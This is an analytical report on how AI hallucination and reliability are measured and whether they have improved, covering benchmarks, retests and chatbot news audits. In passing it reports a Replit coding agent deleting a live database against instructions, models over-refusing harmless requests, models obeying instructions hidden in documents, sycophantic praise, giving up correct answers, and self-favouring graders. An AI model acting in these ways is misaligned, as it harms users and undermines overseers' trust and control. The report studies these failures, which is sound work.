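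In July 2023, news stories reported that ChatGPT was "getting dumber". Their source was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 fell from 97.6% accuracy to 2.4%. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%, which got much less attention.

Every number in this test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On their account, neither version could really do the task.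 GPT-4's usual answer had changed, and because the original test contained only primes, this change looked like a collapse in ability.

They found a similar problem in the study's coding task, where the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without edits had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the answers from running. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside was correct.

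Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added composite numbers, so that always giving the same answer would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. The June score is what one would expect from a model that nearly always says "not prime", as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March score answers part of the criticism, because a model that nearly always said "prime" would also have scored about 50%. If the March version did as well on the primes as in the original test, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. So GPT-4 did get worse at this task with this prompt, but by 33 points rather than the 95 in the original test.

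The revision doesn't support the headline, because it still concerns one narrow task that few people use a chatbot for. The revised paper attributes part of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to, which a different prompt might have fixed. Zou himself said it was very hard to tell in general whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was getting better or worse.

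### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard formula for the size of this sampling error, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of questions, is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

About 95% of the time, the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the rate that an unlimited supply of such questions would give. Opinion pollsters report these 1.96 standard errors as the margin of error.

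| Number of questions | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | ±1.3 points | ±0.8 points |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | ±1.1 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±3.4 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 20 times as many questions has a margin only about 4.5 times smaller. For Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76.4% on the 2,104 memory questions in FACTS, the formula gives ±1.8 points, the same margin Cheng and colleagues published.

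When two models answer separate sets of questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is wider than for either score alone. If both score around 50% on 300 questions each, the gap has to exceed about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with 1.8 points for 6,000 questions each. Giving both models the same questions makes the margin much narrower. If, on 300 shared questions, 25 are answered correctly only by the first model and 10 only by the second, the gap is 5 points and its margin is only about 3.9 points. The margin is smaller because questions that both models got right or both got wrong add almost no uncertainty about which model is better.

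The *n* in the formula is the size of the denominator, which can be much smaller than the test. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, about 630 of 3,000. The rate of about 57% therefore has a margin of nearly 4 points, before allowing for rounding. This denominator shrinks as models answer more questions correctly, so the most accurate models have the least precise hallucination rates.

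Similar questions reduce the effective sample size further. HalluHard's grader checks up to five claims in each of three responses, so 250 conversations in one subject can yield 3,750 claims. If the claims were independent, the margin of error at a rate of 50% would be ±1.6 points. But some errors carry over from one response to the next, so the true margin lies between ±1.6 points and the ±6.2 points for 250 independent observations.

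Rerunning a test doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Because a model's answers to these questions varied so little between runs, they tested each model only once. Their result doesn't show how much a score would change with 6,000 different questions. By the same reasoning as above, GPT-5's net score of −10 has a margin of error of about 2.4 points from the choice of questions alone.

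Sampling error can make rankings on small tests spurious, but it explains few of the larger disagreements between tests. On Vectara's old leaderboard of about 1,000 articles, a rate of 0.8% had a margin of about 0.6 points, so the order of the top models was largely due to chance. The 2023 prime-number test used 500 numbers, and the margin on GPT-4's 97.6% was little more than one point. Testing more primes would have narrowed that margin but left the figure just as misleading. The margin-of-error formula assumes that the questions fairly represent the ability being measured and that the grader is right, so a score of "81%, plus or minus one" can be badly wrong about anything beyond the test.

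### Whether one test can stand for others

A single benchmark is worth paying attention to because tests of general capability, such as mathematics, coding and exam questions, tend to rank models in much the same order. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in scores across standard benchmarks. If a new model does much better than its predecessor on one such test, a reporter will usually be right to say that it does better on others too.

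The evidence that this extends to hallucination is much weaker. Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of general capability, and concluded that a high index score does not reliably predict either strong recall or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they hallucinated often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the leading ones on most capability tests, did better on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

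These are selected examples, and a correlation across all 36 models would have been stronger evidence. That correlation would be harder to interpret now, because Artificial Analysis has made AA-Omniscience part of the index, so some of any agreement between the two would come from this overlap.

A plausible reason for the result is that recalling facts and declining when appropriate are different abilities. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones when the task was to answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse. A net score and a hallucination rate over questions not answered correctly both reflect the two abilities. Plain accuracy depends mostly on recall and probably tracks general capability more closely. A reporter could therefore infer from a strong capability score that a model recalls more facts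 than its predecessor, but not that it is better at declining questions it can't answer.

Averaging several tests doesn't always help, because the tests may measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared an existing safety ranking, based on the average of nine tests, with results on newly generated harmful prompts. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.016. The old ranking was therefore no better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on the new prompts.

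Seven of the nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measured whether its output contains harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670, meaning the rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of models. The new prompts also tested refusal, so the refusal tests unsurprisingly predicted the results better. The other two tests may still be good measures of something else, but including them in the average hid what the seven had in common.

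Deniz and colleagues also found a case where the more capable model did worse. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the score on the new safety prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 85.5% for the largest (27 billion). On the old tests, where nearly every model scored close to 100%, the gap was only 1.1 points. The small model isn't necessarily safer to use, though. Across the models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model can earn a high safety score by refusing too much.

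## Repeated measurements: whether reliability has improved

Because models rank differently on different tests, evidence of a trend has to come from one test at a time, ideally with the same questions, grader and settings for models released over several years. If the tester has to change the questions partway through, running some models on both versions shows how much of the difference in scores comes from the new questions. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience, and its leaderboard plots models' net scores on the old version against the new one.

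### Why few studies qualify

Once a company retires a model, nobody can retest it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) covers 20,575 papers that used closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer. As of June 2026, 72% of these papers relied on at least one model that its developer was phasing out or had withdrawn, and 34% used one that no longer ran at all. Researchers also seldom record the exact version they used, which appeared in only 14% of mentions of closed models.

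A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

Even an unchanged model doesn't always repeat its answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose prime-number test led to the 2023 reports that GPT-4 was getting worse, also measured how often one version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. On a test of 500 questions, a 7% rate means that 35 answers change between runs. If each change is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the score will typically move by about 6 answers, or 1.2 points, so a one-point rise between two models could be noise.

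Human graders can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who rate models' answers raise their standards over time. If so, a model that stayed the same would appear to get worse.

Slow publication also means that a new study is usually about a model more than a year old. Across 1,845 publications that compared language models, the median model was 474 days old when the work appeared online, according to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026). The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gave the example of a study of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, pointed to an April 2026 article that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some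 exam questions. A reader who took such results as news about current models could easily conclude that nothing had improved.

Researchers either give old questions to new models or give new questions to whichever older models still run. Old questions may have ended up in the newer models' training data. New questions are often ones that existing models failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Both problems make progress look faster than it was.

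### AA-Omniscience after a year

AA-Omniscience is the longest-running recall test that still separates the best models. The table compares results from its launch in November 2025 with those on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in December 2026, which uses the harder version 1.1.

| | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 39% | 79% |
| Best net score | 4.8 | 67 |
| Model with the best net score | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude Fable 5.2 |
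| That model's wrong answers, of all questions | 31% | about 12% |
| That model's hallucination rate | 48% | about 57% |
| Lowest hallucination rate of any model | 26% | 4% |

The change of version can't explain the rise in accuracy, because the new version lowered most models' scores. Choosing questions that the models of 2025 often got wrong may have inflated the rise, and so may changing the grader in August 2026, but these effects would have to be very large to account for 40 points. The best models recall far more facts than the best models of a year earlier did.

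They also give fewer false answers to these questions. The top model's hallucination rate rose only because its denominator, the number of questions the model fails to answer correctly, fell even faster than the number of false answers. A journalist could truthfully report either that the top model's false answers had fallen by more than half or that its hallucination rate had risen by nine points.

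Whether models have become better at admitting ignorance depends on the company. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, which is still high but down from GPT-5's 81% when the benchmark launched. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort now matches Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at the benchmark's launch, but it recalled little. Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to Voss, so a model can now combine a low rate with fairly good recall, though several of the most accurate models don't.

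These are the best scores at each date, so they track the strongest models at their most expensive settings. They don't show how much the free or default version of a chatbot improved.

### The Stanford retest of published weaknesses

The broadest evidence comes from Stanford. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings about language models, on topics such as flattery, bias, security and reasoning, and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers. The models, small and large, came out between July 2024 and September 2026. Zou also co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4.

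For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the results by release date and read off the size of the effect on 30 September 2026. They divided this by the size in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the weakness is as strong as it was, and 0 means it has gone. A finding has "expired" if the ratio is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
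| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own output when grading, praising what the user likes, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

A weakness can still exist after it counts as expired. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. If the ratio applies directly to that share, the finding would expire at 11%, when about one in nine cited works would still be fake. The trend line also averages over models, so a weakness can expire while some models still have it.

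Queen and Zou's study comes close to the ideal design, since all 20 models faced the same experiments. But the choice of findings makes a decline more likely. A finding tends to become widely cited because the effect was striking, and some striking effects are partly luck, so repeating the experiment would on average show a smaller effect, even in the same model. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch some of these cases. Developers also read the papers and can train their models to avoid famous mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". And a list of known weaknesses leaves out any that nobody has described yet. The retest is good evidence that most well-known weaknesses have faded, but weaker evidence that models have fewer weaknesses in total.

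News coverage made the findings sound more short-lived than they were. Губайловский reported that nearly half had disappeared, on average after about 16 months. Queen and Zou estimated an expiry date only for findings that expired, so this average excludes the 28 that had not expired. A chart in the same article shows about 60% of the weaknesses still noticeable two years after publication. Turner went further and wrote that most claims about language models fail within "a few months". Individual lifespans varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described this, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

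#### Invented references

Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent references, though some still do. This is one of the largest improvements on record for any kind of hallucination. The improvement may be smaller on harder requests. In the HalluHard test, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2 without web search attached a faulty reference to 28% of its claims on research questions, many of which came from little-cited papers. GPT-5.2 is older than the models that did well in Queen and Zou's test at Stanford, so progress since then could explain part of the difference.

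Meanwhile, Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that hallucinated references rose sharply after the spread of language models, to a conservatively estimated 146,932 in papers published in 2025. This is consistent with the retest, because the number of fake references would double if their share fell from 50% to 5% while people asked for 20 times as many references. Many researchers in 2025 were also using older models than those in the retest.

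#### Flattery

The headline on Губайловский's article said that models flatter users more and more. The increase was in a specific type of flattery, in which a model's praise follows what the user has said they like. Six of the eleven findings that Queen and Zou classed as sycophancy or deception had expired, so the headline is true of one behaviour but misleading about the group as a whole.

One of the expired findings is that models abandon correct answers when challenged. Two weeks after the retest appeared, IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reported nearly the opposite of the retest's result, citing research backed by UNESCO and University College London. The word "eventually" may explain the conflict. If a model gives in to 5% of challenges, it passes a single-challenge test 95% of the time, but a user who challenges it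 ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it to give in. The headline can be true even if each of the 15 models gave in only once. A model can therefore be far less likely than its predecessors to give in to any one challenge and still give in to a persistent user.

In the retest, language models used as graders favoured their own output more than when researchers first measured this tendency. This affects the evidence from other studies, because many hallucination tests use a language model as the grader. A company whose model grades its own answers may now gain more from this bias than it would have in 2023.

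### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability as consistency on simple tasks. The test has 544 questions, more than half of them about images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

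Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers, and the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

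*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) ÷ 360

This gives 100% for six right answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of its four question scores. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right is 96% accurate but has a strict score of 33%.

The five best models averaged 86% on the strict score, but only 2% to 4% of their answers were wrong, so the score does not mean that they fail simple tasks 14% of the time. The choice of score matters most for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on one measure and 63% on the other, compared with 98% and 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

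Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models can do these tasks but don't do them consistently, noting that the top models almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right. That is a very easy standard to meet, because a model passes even if it can do only one of the four questions and never gets the other three right. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest a different explanation. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. These figures would be much further apart if the model were inconsistent. Most of its shortfall comes from a few questions that it reliably gets wrong. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

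The tasks are easy for people, but people also make mistakes on them. Four people tried the first question in each family, without tools. Kelly and colleagues dropped families in which fewer than three of them succeeded, and 9% of the remaining human answers were still wrong. Nobody asked people to answer 16 questions in a row, so the 86% can't be compared with a human result.

#### What the test shows about the trend

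Kelly and colleagues also tested some older models. They had kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of models from the first half of 2026 failed it, so comparing the panel models with later ones would exaggerate progress. The table includes only models outside the panel, each at the highest effort setting tested.

| Older and newer model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
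| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 87% → 97% | 54% → 87% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% → 91% | 47% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67% → 92% | 33% → 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% → 93% | 50% → 74% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% → 87% | 45% → 57% |

Every newer model did better on both scores. Some of the older models may share weaknesses with closely related models on the panel, which would still exaggerate the gain. Comparing the two Fable models avoids most of this problem, because both came out after Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions. Fable 5.2 made fewer than half as many errors as Fable 5.1.

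The trend can reverse at a different setting. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92%, up from 83% for GPT-6 Astra. At low effort, it was 74%, down from 81%. That drop could be due to chance, but the low-effort score on mathematical and symbolic puzzles fell from 92% to 57%, which chance can't explain. A setting with the same name doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. At low effort, the newer model used an average of 14 tokens to think, compared with 65 for the older one.

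Extra reasoning helped much less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting its refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63% to 67%.

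### Agents: reliability measured apart from accuracy

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Mistakes can do more damage here than in a chat. In one incident, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database after instructions not to do so. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent's success rate misses much of what makes it safe to use. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on twelve measures in four groups:

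- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and costs about the same when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: how much of its success rate survives a reworded request, a tool that fails or a change in the format of the data.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data, and how much harm results.

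The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety is reported separately so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose while the overall score improved only slightly.

This is the best available evidence that reliability has lagged behind ability, but part of the lag may come from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the scores over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

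| Success rate on a task | Consistency of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has improved, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0. If many tasks were in this range, some real progress would have shown up as no change or a decline. The definition is useful because it separates agents that fail on known tasks from agents that fail at random, and users can plan around failures only in the first case. But a flat reliability score does not mean that agents fail as often as they used to. The score also counts variation in steps and costs, which matter more to an auditor than to someone who only wants the result.

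These findings are compatible with the large gains on *Humanity's First Exam*. Its strict score rises automatically when a model makes fewer errors, an effect Rabanser and colleagues tried to remove. Their study also first appeared in February 2026, before the models that did best on the simple questions were released.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, recommends also measuring whether agents that act on the outside world can recover from mistakes and whether people can keep them under control. It warns that agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the grader, so trends for agents are subject to the same problems as trends for chatbots. Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes a trend in the worst ones especially hard to measure.

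### Two studies that found newer models worse

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in three families, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4. The later models answered more questions correctly, but they also gave wrong answers where earlier ones had tended to avoid answering. The models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. Rabanser and colleagues cite the study to show that a highly capable system can be unreliable.

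OpenAI's o3 repeated the pattern in 2025, when it declined far fewer questions about people than o1 had. The pattern isn't inevitable, since Google's later Gemini 4 models recall more than the models of 2024 and rarely guess when told not to. The finding about easy questions has held up better. Even the best model still gets about 2% of *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, though the exam's designers chose questions that other models had failed.

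For the other study, Uwe Peters and colleagues collected 4,900 summaries of scientific articles from ten models over one year, as Healthcare in Europe reported. Six models systematically drew broader conclusions than the articles did. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, and newer models did worse than older ones. In the headline of *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Live Science also called the newest models "especially guilty".

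"Newest" there means the newest models in a study from 2025. To find out whether the problem has grown since then, someone would have to give current models the same articles and instructions. The source-based tests are only a rough substitute that would catch some overbroad conclusions, and their results are mixed. On the FACTS suite's test of answering from a document, GPT-5 did far better than o3, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than its predecessor.

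### Trends by kind of error

The evidence is strongest for short answers from leading models. Where no trend is given below, it is usually because nobody has kept the test the same.

| Kind of error | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False answers to hard factual questions | Fell | Artificial Analysis, across a change of version |
| Guessing instead of declining | Differs by company | Artificial Analysis, from 4% to about 59% among recent leading models |
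| Invented references, per request | Fell steeply | Queen and Zou |
| Invented references, total in papers | Rose up to 2025 | Yin |
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Fell on the original test | Queen and Zou |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Rose | Queen and Zou |
| Errors on simple questions | Fell during 2026 | Kelly and colleagues |
| Inconsistent behaviour by agents | Improved slightly up to early 2026 | Rabanser and colleagues |
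| Overbroad or unsupported summaries | No comparable series | Tests changed their articles or graders |

The last row covers some of the most common uses of AI. Vectara has measured summaries since 2023, longer than Artificial Analysis has measured recall, but it replaced its articles and apparently its grader in November 2025. Running a few models from the old leaderboard on the new articles, with both graders, would link the scores from before and after the change, but this would have to happen before the developers withdraw those models.

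## Audits and incident counts from deployed chatbots

Most of the tests described so far put a fixed set of questions to a model under conditions that the tester controls. But most people use a finished product, such as the ChatGPT app, which combines a model with instructions from the company and a web search that draws on whatever is online that day. In an audit, people put realistic questions to the public product and judge its replies. An audit can catch faults outside the model, such as a search tool that fetches an old article.

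Audits are hard to repeat because the right answers change. When journalists asked chatbots in late May 2025 who the Pope was, Leo XIV had been in office for about three weeks, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named his late predecessor at least once. The same question is much easier a year later. Reusing old questions therefore makes an audit easier over time, but auditors who write new ones can't be sure they are equally hard.

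### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The Pope question comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The broadcasters put 30 questions, drawn from what their audiences search for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the reply separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

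The 45% figure that made the news is the share of replies with at least one significant issue of any kind. The most common problem was sourcing. In 31% of replies, the cited page didn't support the claim, or the assistant gave no source or one that nobody could check. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20% of replies, and 14% lacked important context. These shares add up to more than 45% because one reply can have several problems. Subtracting the 20% from the 45% leaves 25% of replies with a significant issue but no significant inaccuracy, which is more than half of the replies counted in the headline figure.

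Gemini also pulled the average up. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, and it accounted for 483 of the 848 such replies. Without Gemini, the 45% figure would have been about 34%. Rates of serious inaccuracy were similar across the four assistants, at between 18% and 22%, so "one in five answers about the news contains a serious inaccuracy" would have been a fairer summary of all four than the 45% figure.

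One in five is still a high rate for questions that weren't designed to be difficult. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity made up quotations from a trade union and a city council about a strike by refuse collectors. A recall test such as SimpleQA would miss the first two errors because its questions are chosen to have answers that should not change.

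The results depended heavily on the question. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, chatbots gave replies with a significant issue other than sourcing 9% of the time, compared with 48% when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A set with more questions like the first would have produced a much lower overall figure.

The broadcasters judging the answers had an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the study calls for it. They also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few people would type this, and it may have led assistants to attach a broadcaster's name to claims from elsewhere. However, many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites and lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may have been getting worse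 answers than the test showed.

#### The comparison with the BBC's first round

The 45% figure covers a single round of testing. To measure change over time, the EBU and BBC compared the BBC's 237 replies with 362 from an earlier BBC study, which tested the same four assistants in December 2024. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The margins of error on these changes, calculated for two separate samples, are about 8 and 7 points. The 14-point drop in significant issues is therefore larger than chance would explain, but the 6-point drop in significant inaccuracies could be due to chance.

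The first round also used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which if anything would make the later results worse. But the BBC had to choose its 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer concerned breaking stories, which would make the later results better. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

Free ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025. The broadcasters don't appear to have published another international round since, so anyone who quotes the 45% figure in late 2026 is describing products from the spring of 2025.

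### NewsGuard and the doubling of false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, published *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) a month before the broadcasters reported an improvement. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

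In each round, NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests every chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading online, with three prompts per claim. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true, and one comes from a "malign actor" who wants help spreading it. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot, or 300 for ten chatbots. Analysts class each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

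Much of the rise came from the chatbots answering more prompts. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and repeated a false claim in 18%, so 26% of their answers were false (18 ÷ 69). In August 2025 they answered every prompt, and 35% of their answers were false. The rate nearly doubled across all prompts but rose by about a third among answered ones. If the chatbots had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same share of false answers as in 2024, the rate across all prompts would still have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. Refusals also fell in the broadcasters' tests, from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5%.

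The share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. For every 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones than a year earlier. Whether that made them worse depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with a refusal. The same was true of OpenAI's o3, which answered questions that o1 had declined.

NewsGuard published the figures needed for this calculation, but it used "fail rate" for two different measures. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate doubles". Further down, it reported that a "broader fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. In its monthly reports from that summer, NewsGuard used "fail rate" for the broader measure.

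#### How the choice of month changes the trend

MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports that 90 of 300 replies contained misinformation in NewsGuard's first round, in July 2024. Comparing July to July gives the opposite result to comparing August to August. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Round | False claim repeated | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers |
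|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between July 2024 and July 2025, the rate of false claims fell by a third across all prompts and by half among answered prompts. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) called the fail rate "markedly lower" than in June. Fifteen days after publishing that report, NewsGuard announced that false claims had nearly doubled in a year.

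The chatbots probably did not become so much worse within a month, although ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 and NewsGuard tested one chatbot fewer. The more obvious change is that each round uses ten new claims. In its report on June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) attributed that month's poor results to breaking news, because false claims spread before reliable reporting was available. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports this explanation. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others. If fact-checkers had addressed all ten claims one month and none the next, the failure rate could therefore rise from 7% to 24% with no change in the chatbots.

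With so few claims, the results are also imprecise. The margin of error on the 35% would be about 5 points if all 300 replies were independent, but about 30 points if every chatbot tended to fail on the same claims, because the effective sample would then be closer to ten. The true margin is somewhere between the two, and probably large enough to make comparing any two single months unreliable. Comparing twelve-month averages for each year would be much better.

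NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly rounds. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots, lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026 but requires readers to fill in a form to download the result.

#### Prompts written to produce falsehoods

NewsGuard's average gives the same weight to honest questions and requests for propaganda. In a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, error rates were about 10% for neutral prompts, 60% for leading ones and 80% for malicious ones, according to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*. The average was 50%. With a hypothetical mix of 90% neutral, 8% leading and 2% malicious prompts, it would be about 15%.

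NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the design on the grounds that people ask leading questions and propagandists use chatbots. Both points are true, and a test with only neutral questions would miss these failures. The leading prompts belong in any estimate of how often chatbots mislead people, because someone who half believes a rumour is likely to ask about it that way. The malicious prompts measure safeguards against misuse rather than the reliability of answers, because a propagandist who gets a fake article knows that it is false. Publishing separate rates for neutral, leading and malicious prompts in every round would let readers use the one they need.

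NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since AI companies are among the customers for its data on false claims.

### A comparison with search engines

A failure rate means more when readers know how the alternative performs. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on an audit of chatbots that also tested search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, with no malicious prompts. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access, and NPR put them to four search engines.

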